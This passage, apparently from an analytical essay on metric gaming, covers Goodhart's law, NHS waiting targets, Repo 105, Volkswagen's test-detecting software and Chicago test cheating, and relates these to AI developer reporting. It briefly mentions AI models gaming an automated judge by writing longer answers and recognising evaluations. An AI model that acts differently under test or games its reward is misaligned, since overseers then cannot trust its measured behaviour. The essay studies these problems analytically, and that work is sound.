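All of these results except the last row depend on total effort staying at 6. If pressure leads the developer to hire more people, the outcome can be much better. With no limit on effort, real safety work rises to 7.5, though the metric overstates the improvement because half of its rise comes from gaming. Gaming also becomes worthwhile at any $k$ above zero, because it no longer takes time from anything else. The developer breaks even at 6.75 units of effort, doing 6 units of real safety work and reporting a metric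 of 4.5. Pressure therefore does some good here, even with the gaming, if it increases total effort by more than an eighth.

This is probably the main disagreement between people who like targets and people who don't. A rich company can increase its safety budget quickly, but experienced safety researchers are scarce, so in the short run it may have to reassign the ones it already has. The numbers in the example are invented, and only field evidence can show how large either effect is.

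### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The teacher and the developer both respond to a reward, but a metric can mislead a regulator even when nobody is responding to one. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a metric can diverge from a goal, and uses "regulator" to mean anyone who acts on a metric.

*Regressional* Goodhart happens because every metric contains some noise, so selecting the best values also selects for good luck. Suppose that real safety and luck contribute equally to the differences between factories' injury rates. If a factory reports 10 fewer injuries than average, the best guess is that real safety accounts for only 5 of them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone, and calls it the easiest form to beat, because a regulator can scale its estimates down, though it still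 won't know which factories were lucky. This also complicates auditing, because errors in a top-ranked company's figures will tend to make it look better than it is, even if everyone was honest.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when a metric reaches values at which its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Suppose well-run companies submit their accident investigations within 30 days, while badly run ones take 90. A company that submits them within one day has probably not investigated anything. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows. A regulator can't easily predict this failure from ordinary data, which contains few extreme values.

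*Causal* Goodhart happens when the regulator acts on a metric that doesn't cause the outcome. For example, companies with many safety officers might have fewer accidents because good managers both hire safety officers and maintain the equipment. If the regulator requires every company to employ ten safety officers, companies will hire the officers but won't get better managers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem in AI training. Longer answers may tend to be better because they contain more information, but a model that learns to write longer answers to score higher with an automated judge doesn't necessarily write better ones.

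*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone whose aims differ from those of whoever set the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras to collect it. In a reporting system, a factory that gets credit for every hazard it fixes could leave hazards that are cheap to fix in place, so that it can get credit for fixing them later. Of the four forms, this is the closest to Campbell's law and the only one that requires anybody to game the metric.

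The four often occur together but need different remedies. Auditors can catch the factory with the planted hazards, but they would find nothing wrong at the companies with ten safety officers each, because those companies did exactly what the regulator asked.

The harm from heavy pressure on a metric also depends on how wrong the metric can be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how common very large errors are. If they are common enough, the best values may be mostly error, and pushing for better ones can be counter-productive. This gives regulators a reason to check the best reported values first, although they more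 naturally investigate the worst.

### Reacting less in order to learn more

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, turned a version of Campbell's sliding scale into a theorem. In their model, each organisation has an honest figure $\eta$, which it would report if nobody reacted. It also has some ability or willingness to game, $\gamma$. If $w$ is the weight that the decision-maker puts on the reported figure, the organisation reports

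$$x = \eta + m w \gamma$$

where $m$ is how easy the figure is to manipulate in general. The decision-maker sees only $x$ and wants to treat each organisation according to its $\eta$.

A naive regulator studies old data, from before anyone had a reason to game, and gives the figure a weight of 1. Organisations then start gaming, so the differences between their reports partly reflect how good they are at it. The regulator gathers new data and lowers the weight, and the organisations adjust again. This can go on until the weight fits the data that organisations produce in response to it. Frankel and Kartik give an example with $m=1$, in which honest figures and gaming ability vary by the same amount and are unrelated. The weight settles at about 0.68, but the best weight is 0.59.

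| Weight on the figure | Share of real differences the figure explains | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive) | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.68 (matches the data it produces) | 68% | 0.32 |
| 0.59 (best) | 74% | 0.29 |
| 0 (ignores the figure) | 100% | 1.00 |

The last two columns follow from their formulas if the regulator corrects for the average amount of gaming. The naive regulator does no better than one that ignores the figure.

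At a weight of 0.68, the regulator is using the data as well as it can, so lowering the weight slightly makes its use of the data almost no worse. But the lower weight immediately reduces gaming, which makes the data more accurate. The regulator therefore benefits from lowering the weight until any further reduction would lose more from under-using the data than it would gain from better accuracy.

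The lower weight is hard to stick to because, once the better data comes in, the regulator's best response would be a weight of 0.74. If organisations expect the regulator to raise the weight, they will game accordingly, and it will end up back at 0.68. Writing the lower weight into law is one way to make the commitment credible.

The benefit in this example is modest, since the error is only about 9% lower at 0.59 than at 0.68. Most of the improvement came from abandoning the naive weight. Frankel and Kartik show that the benefit can be much larger in some cases where the worst organisations are also the most eager to game. The benefit disappears if every organisation games equally, because the regulator can then subtract the same amount from each report.

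They also assume that organisations respond only by gaming. If raising the figure also takes real work that the regulator values, a stronger reaction to the figure may be better. A regulator of hospital waits is partly in this position, since it wants shorter waits as well as accurate information about them. With several metrics, the regulator should reduce its reaction most for those that are easiest to manipulate.

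### Whether a report-only duty removes the pressure

A report-only duty corresponds to the last row of the table above, which suggests the figure could be very informative. The regulator can still use it to decide what to ask about next. But others may read it too. Investors can sell their shares, customers can choose a competitor, and a newspaper can print a ranking.

In the example with six units of effort, $\beta$ is the sum of all these reactions. Suppose penalties account for 1.0 of the 1.5 in $\beta$, and everyone else's reactions account for 0.5. A report-only duty, which has no penalties, would then reduce the loss of real safety work from 0.5 to about 0.17. It would reduce the loss very little if investors cared much more about a number than the regulator does.

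The regulator can't limit how strongly other readers react to the figures, and those readers have little reason to hold back themselves. As Frankel and Kartik point out, a bank that deliberately made less use of credit scores would be at a disadvantage to other banks. Colleges face the same problem with admissions tests, and an investor comparing two AI developers would too. Investors as a group are therefore likely to react more strongly than is best for the accuracy of the figures.

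Keeping the reports confidential is one way to reduce this pressure. Frankel and Kartik cite several papers in which hiding what people do makes it easier to learn what they are like, because they have less reason to try to look good. But outsiders then can't see when a regulator ignores an alarming figure, and the reports could still leak or come out in court.

Companies also have to believe that the duty will remain report-only. A government with two years of informative data will be tempted to use it to set a threshold, just as Frankel and Kartik's regulator is tempted to put more weight on the data. A company that expects a threshold has a reason to start shaping its figures in the first year.

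A figure can also influence the people who produce it. Managers sometimes start to treat a metric as if it were the goal, which accounting researchers call *surrogation*. In experiments, Bill Tayler and colleagues found that this can happen when managers merely see a measure, even if their pay doesn't depend on it. A reporting duty with no penalties and no outside readers could therefore still change what a company focuses on.

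Readers of most hospital and power plant metrics want the same thing, such as shorter waits or fewer reactor shutdowns. Readers of an AI developer's metrics may disagree. If a company's AI systems carry out a large share of its research, that might impress investors who hope for fast progress and worry a regulator for the same reason. The developer has an incentive to count generously when it is raising money and strictly when it expects new rules. Both could happen in the same year, so a regulator can't assume it knows whether the figure is too high or too low.

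## Gaming thresholds, categories and reporting dates

Hospitals in England have worked under a four-hour limit in A&E for over twenty years, and researchers can link the waits to deaths, so English waiting times give unusually good evidence of how much gaming and real work a target produces. Much of the gaming there, and in other industries, can be done without false data. An organisation can get a case just inside a threshold, move it into a category with easier rules, or change its position only for the day of measurement.

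### Just inside the limit

From 2001 to 2005, the government gave every NHS trust in England a yearly rating of zero to three stars. A trust that failed a few key targets could get no stars, and its chief executive could be fired. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share of A&E patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Bevan had helped to develop the ratings.

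Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The target dated from 1996, but for years it had little effect. In the year to March 2000, only one of the 17 trusts with comparable data beat 75%, and two were below 40%. After the target began to count towards trusts' star ratings, 14 of the 17 beat it, and the worst managed 71%. Wales had the same target without star ratings, and its ambulance service stayed at about 50%.

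The improvement was partly false. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes what inspectors found when they plotted ambulance response times. Normally the number of calls falls gradually with each extra minute, but at some trusts it jumped just before eight minutes and dropped sharply after. This is *bunching*, an excess of reported values just on the favourable side of a threshold. The inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" times to bring them under eight minutes, which looks a lot like falsification. But crews who hurried when about to miss the limit would also have produced some bunching, so a spike doesn't prove falsification.

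A&E times also bunched at four hours, though less dramatically. To meet the limit, some hospitals drafted in extra staff, which helps patients as long as the staff stay. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them in time, which tied up ambulances that other people needed. To meet a separate 12-hour limit on waiting for a bed, some put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. NHS England's current definitions of an arrival and a ward rule out most of this.

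Patients' accounts suggest that the improvement was real but smaller than the official figures showed. In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients left within four hours, while only 77% of patients in a survey said they had, up from 69% two years earlier. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but there is no obvious reason why their errors would have shifted in hospitals' favour over those two years.

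### How to measure a spike

Estimating how many patients' waits a target has changed requires knowing what the waits would have been without it. No systematic data exist from before the four-hour limit, and it applied to every hospital in England at once, so there was no control group. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) used the waits recorded under the limit to estimate what the distribution would have been without it. Their data covered 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013.

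They sorted the visits into ten-minute slots by the time the patient had spent in the department, and fitted a curve to the counts:

$$c_j = \sum_{i=0}^{10}\beta_i w_j^{\,i} + \sum_{k=w^-}^{w^+}\gamma_k \mathbf{1}[w_j=k] + u_j$$

Here $c_j$ is the number of patients in slot $j$, $w_j$ is the longest wait in that slot, and $u_j$ is noise. The first sum is a smooth curve. The second gives each slot between $w^-$ and $w^+$ its own adjustment, so the spike and the dip after it don't affect the fit of the curve. The smooth curve alone then estimates how many patients each slot would have had without the limit.

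They set $w^-$ at 180 minutes, where the observed counts visibly start to change. They then moved $w^+$ outwards until, at 400 minutes, the extra patients before four hours equalled the missing patients after it. The two must match because the limit shifts patients along the distribution without creating new ones. If the curve predicts 300 patients in a slot just before four hours and the hospital records 900, the 600 extra patients must be missing from later slots.

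According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020), more than 10% of all patients left in the last ten minutes before the four-hour limit. If everyone had left at a steady rate over the four hours, about 4% would have left in each ten-minute period.

Gruber and colleagues give several reasons to think that most of these patients really did leave at the recorded times. People who invent times tend to favour certain final digits, but the digits in these records were spread evenly enough to suggest that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of them. Someone careful enough to vary the digits would pass this test. But 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011/12, and managers willing to falsify records would presumably have changed a few more to meet it. Admissions and costs also changed sharply at four hours,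 which edited times alone wouldn't explain.

The method assumes that the limit didn't affect patients who left within three hours, so it would exaggerate the benefit if doctors had neglected quick cases to speed up slow ones. To check, Gruber and colleagues looked at how long new arrivals waited when many patients in the department were close to four hours. Those likely to need more than three hours waited noticeably longer, but quicker cases didn't. Doctors therefore seem to have taken the time from other slow cases, and the estimate already includes those.

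The method needs many cases. With only a few large AI training runs a year, a regulator could hardly tell bunching below a compute threshold from coincidence.

### What the four-hour limit did to patients

Patients who would have stayed five hours are usually sicker than those who would have stayed three, and more likely to need admission. Shortening the sicker patients' stays to 3 hours 55 minutes raises the admission rate just before the limit, even if doctors treat everyone as before. Gruber and colleagues calculated how much of the change this mixing of patients would cause and attributed the rest to the target.

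| Outcome for affected patients | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the department | 21 minutes less | −8% |
| Admissions to hospital | 4.6 percentage points more | +12% |
| Tests in A&E | 0.1 more per patient | +5% |
| Cost of hospital stays over 30 days | $126 more | +5% |
| Deaths within 30 days | 0.4 percentage points fewer | −14% |
| Deaths within a year | 0.3 percentage points fewer | −3% |

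The extra admissions look like gaming. On average, they did not significantly increase procedures or days in hospital, so hospitals probably admitted many of these patients mainly to stop the clock. The government still paid hospitals for these admissions.

The fall in deaths is much harder to dismiss. It is surprisingly large for a 21-minute cut in waits, though patients who left before the four-hour limit because of the target, rather than after it, left 59 minutes sooner on average. Either the shorter waits or the extra admissions could have prevented the deaths, so Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients in which only one of the two varied. Patients with more dangerous diagnoses had larger cuts in waiting but no larger rise in admissions, and deaths among them fell more. When the wards were full, hospitals admitted fewer extra patients but cut waits by about as much, and the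 fall in deaths stayed roughly the same. Both comparisons suggest that the shorter waits prevented the deaths. The largest benefits were in conditions such as sepsis and stroke, where speed matters, and there was no benefit for several cancers.

This assumes that the patients whom doctors hurried through were similar to those who stayed past four hours. The two groups matched on age and on how many had come by ambulance. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which should, if anything, make the estimated benefit too small. Doctors also had little opportunity to choose which patients to hurry, because a typical department had only three or four approaching the limit at any time.

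The Institute for Fiscal Studies, where Stoye works, estimates that the limit led to about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. If each survivor gained only one year, the cost was about $43,000 per year of life, at the upper end of what the NHS usually accepts. The estimate assumes that the limit disappeared overnight and hospitals kept the staff and computer systems they had acquired to meet it, so it excludes any benefit from the staff and systems themselves.

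### The target in 2026

The formal standard is still for 95% of A&E patients to leave within four hours, but hospitals in England have missed it since 2015, according to an emergency medicine briefing on PoliticsHome. The government set an easier goal of 78% for March 2026. The Independent's *What the latest NHS hospital figures for England show* (2026) reports that only 72.5% of patients left within four hours in January, and a record 71,517 waited more than twelve hours for a bed after the decision to admit them. NHS England's *March was busiest month ever for A&Es amid meningitis outbreak* (2026) puts the four-hour share for March at 77.1%, the best since July 2021 but just short of the goal.

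In 2006, Bevan and Hood wrote that nobody would want to return to when over 20% of patients spent more than four hours in A&E. In March 2026 the share was 22.9%, almost the same as in 2002. The four-hour target was in force for most of the years between, so a target alone evidently can't keep waits down when demand outgrows staff and beds.

The target may not save as many lives now either. The mortality estimate uses data from years when most hospitals met the target or came close. In October 2025, the share of patients within the four-hour limit ranged from 29.0% at Kingston Hospital in London to 96.7% at Moorfields, a specialist eye hospital, according to The Independent's *NHS hospital performance in England* (2025). At a hospital where most patients stay past four hours, staff can't rush every one of them through at the last minute. Staff also don't improve their result on the metric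 by hurrying a patient who has already passed the limit.

### Moving cases into another category

The star ratings used a maximum wait for planned operations, which fell from 18 months in 2001 to 9 months in 2004. Scotland ran a very similar health service but didn't adopt the English regime of published ratings and sackings. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared the changes in England and Scotland over the same years, which removes the effect of anything that affected both countries equally. The English targets cut the average wait by 13 days, and the longest waits by much more.

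English hospitals also treated more planned patients. Propper and colleagues found no sign that the hospitals had neglected emergency patients or moved people up the list just because they were about to breach the limit. A companion paper, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), looked at the share of people waiting over 6, 9 and 12 months. The share fell relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished figures, though the size of the effect differed between the two.

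They did find gaming by category. The target applied to each hospital's active list of patients who were ready for surgery, but not to its deferred list of people who were medically unfit for the operation or couldn't come on the date offered. Time on the deferred list didn't count, so someone who waited eleven months, two of them on that list, had officially waited nine. Under the targets, hospitals deferred more patients and removed more from the lists altogether. Propper and colleagues concluded from measures of patients' health that this did no harm.

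That was true on average, but not everywhere. In Bristol, an eye department met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Bevan and Hood cite an estimate that at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. A comparison of two countries could easily miss this. Twenty-five people hardly change a national average, and Propper and colleagues looked at emergency admissions and lengths of stay, which a missed eye appointment wouldn't alter.

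Family doctors had to offer every patient an appointment within two working days, so many practices stopped taking bookings for later dates. In one survey, 30% of patients said they couldn't book three or more working days ahead. The target was meant to improve access, but it made access worse for patients who wanted a later appointment, because they had to ring again nearer the time.

Hospitals still take people off waiting lists for reasons other than treatment. In The Independent's *NHS waiting list falls to lowest level in almost three years*, Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, pointed out that the list had shrunk in late 2025 although the balance between new referrals and treatments had barely changed. She gave "data cleaning" as one likely reason. Removing duplicates and people who have died or had the operation elsewhere makes the figure more accurate, but a reader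 who sees only the total may think the hospitals treated all those people.

Narrower targets create more categories to move cases between. When ministers considered replacing the four-hour limit in 2020, one proposal was a target for emergency treatment of the most severe conditions. The Institute for Fiscal Studies warned that hospitals might manipulate recorded diagnoses. It also thought the existing limit worked well partly because it covered people whose stroke or sepsis nobody had recognised yet.

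Categories can do more harm when an organisation has to change a real product to qualify for an easier one. Japan's fuel-economy standard for cars drops in steps as weight rises. Suppose cars below 1,200 kg must travel 18 km on a litre of petrol, and those at or above that weight must travel 17 km. A 1,190 kg car that travels 17.5 km fails. The manufacturer could improve the engine, or it could add 10 kg of metal, which would make the car pass but burn slightly more petrol.

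Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found that Japanese manufacturers did add weight. Over ten years and two rule changes, the weights of new cars bunched at the steps. In an early draft, they put the share of vehicles bunched there at 10%. They estimated that the extra weight, which makes a car more dangerous to other people in a crash, cost about $1,500 for each altered car and $700 million a year across the market.

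The steps in the standard made the gaming easy to see, because a manufacturer gains nothing from extra weight until the car reaches the next step. A standard that fell smoothly with weight would remove the bunching but not the incentive, since every extra kilogram would help a little. Cars of all weights might get heavier without causing a spike in the data, so a regulator that finds no bunching can't conclude that nobody is gaming the rule.

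### Changing position for one day

A bank's balance sheet can change by billions of dollars in an afternoon, but the regulator and the public may see it only four times a year. Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, took advantage of this with a transaction it called Repo 105.

In an ordinary repurchase agreement, or repo, a bank hands over bonds for cash and promises to buy them back a few days later at a slightly higher price. This is a loan, and accountants treat it as one, so the bonds stay on the bank's balance sheet along with the debt. In a Repo 105, Lehman handed over bonds worth at least $105 for every $100 of cash. Lehman argued that the larger than usual gap between the bonds' value and the cash allowed it to record a sale under the accounting rules. The bonds left the balance sheet, and Lehman used the cash to pay off other debts. A few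 days after the quarter ended, it borrowed again to buy the bonds back.

Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, set out the amounts in his 2010 report. Lehman defined net leverage as its assets, after certain deductions, divided by its capital, and a lower figure made the bank look safer.

| Quarter ending | Removed through Repo 105 | Net leverage reported | Without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
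| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman paid more for these deals than for ordinary repos, and it had to run them through London because no American law firm would confirm that they were true sales. It didn't tell investors about them. Whether the figures were accurate depends on how you read the accounting rule, but Valukas concluded that they were materially misleading. No regulator had set a limit on net leverage. Lehman was trying to impress investors and credit rating agencies, and a duty only to report the figure wouldn't have removed that incentive.

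Other banks do something similar with ordinary repos, without stretching an accounting rule, by borrowing and lending less for a few days. Benjamin Munyan's *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (2015) used confidential data to show that foreign banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from one large American repo market at the end of every quarter, about a tenth of that market. Money market funds, which lend to these banks, then had to put their cash elsewhere.

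The size of these swings seems to depend on how banks calculate their leverage ratio, a minimum of capital against total assets. Many European banks used the balance sheet on the last day of the quarter, while American banks used daily averages. The Bank for International Settlements found in its 2018 *Annual Economic Report* that the year-end drop in repo business at large euro-area banks had grown from about $35 billion to more than $145 billion after they began to disclose the ratio in 2015. The swings were smaller at American and British banks, whose ratios used averages. Taxes and levies on year-end balances probably explain part of the European drop, but they don't easily explain why it grew so much after 2015.

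Averaging a metric over the whole quarter removes most of the reward for shrinking just before the reporting date. If a bank sheds $50 billion of assets for the last five days of a 91-day quarter, its quarter-end figure falls by $50 billion but its daily average by only about $2.7 billion. To lower the average by $50 billion, it would have to stay smaller all quarter, which is what the regulator wanted. However, producing reliable figures for every day costs the bank more than producing them four times a year. In 2019 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, told banks to disclose leverage ratios that use daily averages for repos and similar deals. In 2024 it proposed using averages instead of year-end figures in the scores that determine how much extra capital the largest banks need.

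Hospitals have reporting dates too. According to Bevan and Hood, doctors in the early 2000s reported that hospitals had cancelled operations while the government was measuring A&E waits. The 78% goal for 2026 and a goal for planned treatment within 18 weeks both applied to March. Scobie predicted that meeting the treatment goal would probably mean "pulling money out of other areas quite suddenly for a temporary boost". A similar effort may partly explain the rise in the four-hour share from January to March, though January is always a bad month. A goal for the yearly average would give trusts less reason to concentrate their efforts in March.

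### When a gamed target still leaves people better off

Waits in A&E and the weights of Japanese cars both bunch at thresholds, but the effects on people were very different. The easiest way to get a patient out of A&E within four hours is often to see them sooner, which is roughly what the target was meant to achieve. Even a hospital that cared only about its score would have treated some stroke patients faster. Carmakers can most easily move a car into a class with a weaker fuel-economy standard by making it heavier, so the driver buys more petrol. Lehman's repos made the bank no safer, because the bonds came back within days.

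A target's effects also depend on how bad the service was before. Around 2000, it was widely agreed that English waits were far too long, and Propper and colleagues suggest that targets may work better in such cases. Health spending was also rising fast, so hospitals could hire staff as well as reassign them. In a well-run service with a frozen budget, the same limit might have produced a similar spike but saved fewer lives and led to more cancelled eye appointments.

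Gruber and colleagues could not have shown that the four-hour limit saved lives without the Office for National Statistics' death records, which were separate from the hospitals' waiting times. In the waiting times alone, the patients who left at 3 hours 55 minutes would have looked like evidence that the target had failed.

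## Behaving differently under test and falsifying data

NHS England closed many loopholes in the four-hour limit by defining its terms more exactly. Exact definitions don't help when a product detects the test and behaves differently during it, when staff tamper with the data, or when powerful people pressure the body that publishes the number. Detecting any of this usually requires evidence beyond the reported figures. In four well-documented cases, finding that evidence took roughly three to nine years.

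### Volkswagen's diesel cars

American regulators approve new cars based on a laboratory test. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a prescribed sequence of speeds, and instruments measure its exhaust emissions. Using the same sequence for every car makes the results comparable, but it also makes the test easy to recognise. The limit for Volkswagen's diesels was 0.07 grams per mile of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and asthma.

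Volkswagen's engine software detected emissions tests from signs including the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, according to the violation notice that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in September 2015. A car going 50 miles an hour with no movement of the steering wheel, for example, is probably on test rollers. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during testing. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides (NOx).

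Volkswagen didn't have to invent any measurements, because the cars really were that clean in the laboratory. It broke the law by installing the software and concealing it. A more exact description of the test would only have told its engineers more about what to look for. (Some AI models can also recognise an evaluation, without anyone having programmed them to.)

The discovery was partly luck. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted to know how European diesels sold in America performed on real roads. It expected them to do well, because American limits were stricter, and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) date the first contact with their team at West Virginia University to November 2012. The team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and got $69,000.

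Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and drove them on a variety of routes in California. One car also made a trip of nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. According to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much NOx as the limit allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much. Thirty-five times the limit is about 2.5 grams per mile.

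The team also had two of the cars tested on rollers at the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator. A car with a broken catalyst would do badly both on the rollers and on the road, so a broken catalyst can't explain why a car passes on the rollers but fails on the road. Repeating the official roller test more often would not have revealed this discrepancy.

After the study came out, regulators still needed 16 months to get an admission from Volkswagen. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update that did little. It confessed only when the regulators made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. In a talk, Thiruvengadam (2019) credited California's regulator with having "carried the torch".

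By then the cars had been on sale for about seven years. The notice covered roughly 482,000 of them in the United States, according to Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*, and Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to US criminal charges and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. A separate settlement of up to $14.7 billion paid for buying back cars and reducing pollution. The penalties alone were about 60,000 times what the study cost. Even a penalty that large may not deter a company that thinks it is unlikely to be caught, and before 2012 Volkswagen had some reason to think so.

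### Official and real fuel consumption in Europe

Carmakers can also do well in laboratory tests without breaking the law. ICCT (2015) distinguished Volkswagen's device from legal loopholes that let manufacturers "observe the letter of a regulation while disregarding its spirit and intent". European fuel figures show how much such loopholes can matter. A car's carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions depend almost entirely on how much fuel it burns, so drivers can check the official figure by recording how much fuel they buy.

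Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, used records from a German website where drivers log their fuel and mileage. Cars registered in 2001 emitted 4% more CO2 on the road than in the official test. For cars registered in 2016, the gap was about 37%. The EU began to introduce a more realistic test in 2017, and the gap was about 8% for cars registered under the new test in 2018.

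The EU also decided to measure the gap. Since 2021, new cars have had to carry a device that records their lifetime fuel consumption and distance. Manufacturers collect the readings at repairs and services or over a wireless connection, and since 2023 governments have collected them at periodic inspections if the owner agrees. The European Environment Agency's latest dataset covers 9.9 million cars and vans. Much of the data comes through the manufacturers, so it is less independent than the drivers' own records, although manufacturers have to demonstrate that the devices are accurate.

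Across petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid cars, the gap measured by the devices was 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. The gap in drivers' records was 11–12%, perhaps because they leave out company cars. The European Commission's first figures for 2021 cars, from an earlier and smaller batch of data, were 23.7% for petrol and 18.1% for diesel, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. All of these are well below 37%, but the gap has started to widen again.

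For plug-in hybrids, which can run on a charged battery or on fuel, Díaz and colleagues found a gap between road and test results of 265% for 2021 cars and 401% for 2023 cars. Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* gives newer figures from the official data. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams of CO2 per kilometre on the road, against 24 in the test. Ordinary combustion cars emitted 169. Transport & Environment campaigns for electric cars, but anyone can check its arithmetic against the published data.

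Most of this gap comes from the official figure's assumption about the share of its distance that a plug-in hybrid will drive on its battery, which regulators call the *utility factor*. The formula assumes a larger share for cars with longer electric range. Techno-Science's *Plug-in hybrids* reports that the assumed share was about 80% for cars registered from 2021 to 2023, while the real share was close to 20%.

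Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery. If the official test assumes that 80% of driving is electric, the car's official figure is 30 grams. If the owner drives only 20% of the distance on electricity, the car emits 120. Fitting a bigger battery that raises the assumed share to 85% cuts the official figure by a quarter, to 22.5, even if the owner never plugs the car in. In the real data, cars with longer electric range didn't cover a larger share of their distance on electricity.

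The EU sets each manufacturer's CO2 target in terms of official emissions values. Between 2018 and 2023, the official average for new cars fell by 28%, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by 15%. Excluding fully electric cars, the official average fell by 16% and real emissions by 1%, so almost none of the official improvement in cars with engines occurred on the road.

The EU tightened the assumption for plug-in hybrids in 2025 and plans to tighten it again in 2027, but carmakers are lobbying to cancel the second change. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* reports that three European Parliament committees backed keeping the current method for EU-made plug-in hybrids until the end of 2029, then updating it every year to match real driving. Until a rule like this takes effect, a manufacturer can count a car that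 emits 145 grams as emitting 24, even though the gap is known.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

In Chicago's public schools, teachers or administrators used to tidy pupils' answer sheets before sending them in, erasing stray pencil marks and darkening faint ones. This gave them an easy opportunity to change wrong answers. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for signs of this in the answers that pupils in grades three to seven gave on a multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000. They couldn't look for erasures because they had no access to the sheets.

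Their first indicator was a jump in scores that didn't last. Pupils whose teacher has changed their answers haven't learned anything, so they should do badly the following year. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class by its average gain on a scale from 0 to 1, both this year ($r_t$) and for the same pupils next year ($r_{t+1}$), and calculated

$$\text{SCORE} = r_t^2 + (1-r_{t+1})^2$$

A class at 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 1.71, close to the maximum of 2. A class with a good teacher might be at 0.95 and then 0.60, which scores 1.06.

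The second indicator combined four signs of altered answers: blocks of identical answers that were unlikely to arise by chance, unusual similarity across the whole test, similarity concentrated on a few questions, and pupils who got hard questions right but missed easy ones. It means little if ten bright pupils all answer the first five questions correctly, because those are usually the easy ones, but if fifteen weak pupils all give the same correct answers to the last five, somebody may have helped them.

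An honest class can have strange answers or a large temporary jump in scores, but it is unlikely to have both. Suppose that, based on the rate in ordinary classes, 60 of the 1,000 classes with the strangest answers should also have such a jump. If 260 do, about 200 have probably cheated, though this doesn't show which ones.

Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year, with estimates ranging from 3.4% to 5.6% depending on the cut-off. The true figure is probably higher, because their method missed most moderate cheating. When they altered real data to imitate a teacher correcting three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, the method detected the cheating only 4% of the time. With six answers for half the class, it did so less than 60% of the time. It wrongly flagged good teachers who raised scores by the same amount only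 2% of the time.

In spring 2002, the school system let them check their method by retesting over 100 classrooms a few weeks after the original test, under conditions that made cheating impossible. These are the results for reading, as gains since spring 2001:

| Classrooms | Gain on original test | Gain on retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers but no large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 |
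| Large gain but normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| All Chicago classrooms | 14.3 | no retest |

Pupils in the most suspicious classrooms lost more than half their gain within weeks. A harder retest can't explain this, because pupils with apparently good teachers did slightly better than before. The school system used the results to start disciplinary action against some of its teachers, principals and other staff.

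Cheating also increased in low-scoring classes once scores carried penalties. Until 1996, parents and teachers mainly used the scores to see how a child was doing. The city then began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and to hold back pupils in some grades who missed a minimum score. On any one test, about 1.1% of classrooms met Jacob and Levitt's strictest definition of cheating. In a class one standard deviation below average, probation raised the likelihood of cheating by 0.43 percentage points, and the rule on holding pupils back raised it by about 0.65. Cheating didn't increase in classes with average or better pupils. The city could close a failing school and dismiss its staff. The threat was evidently enough to encourage cheating, because the city never did this to an elementary school on probation in those years.

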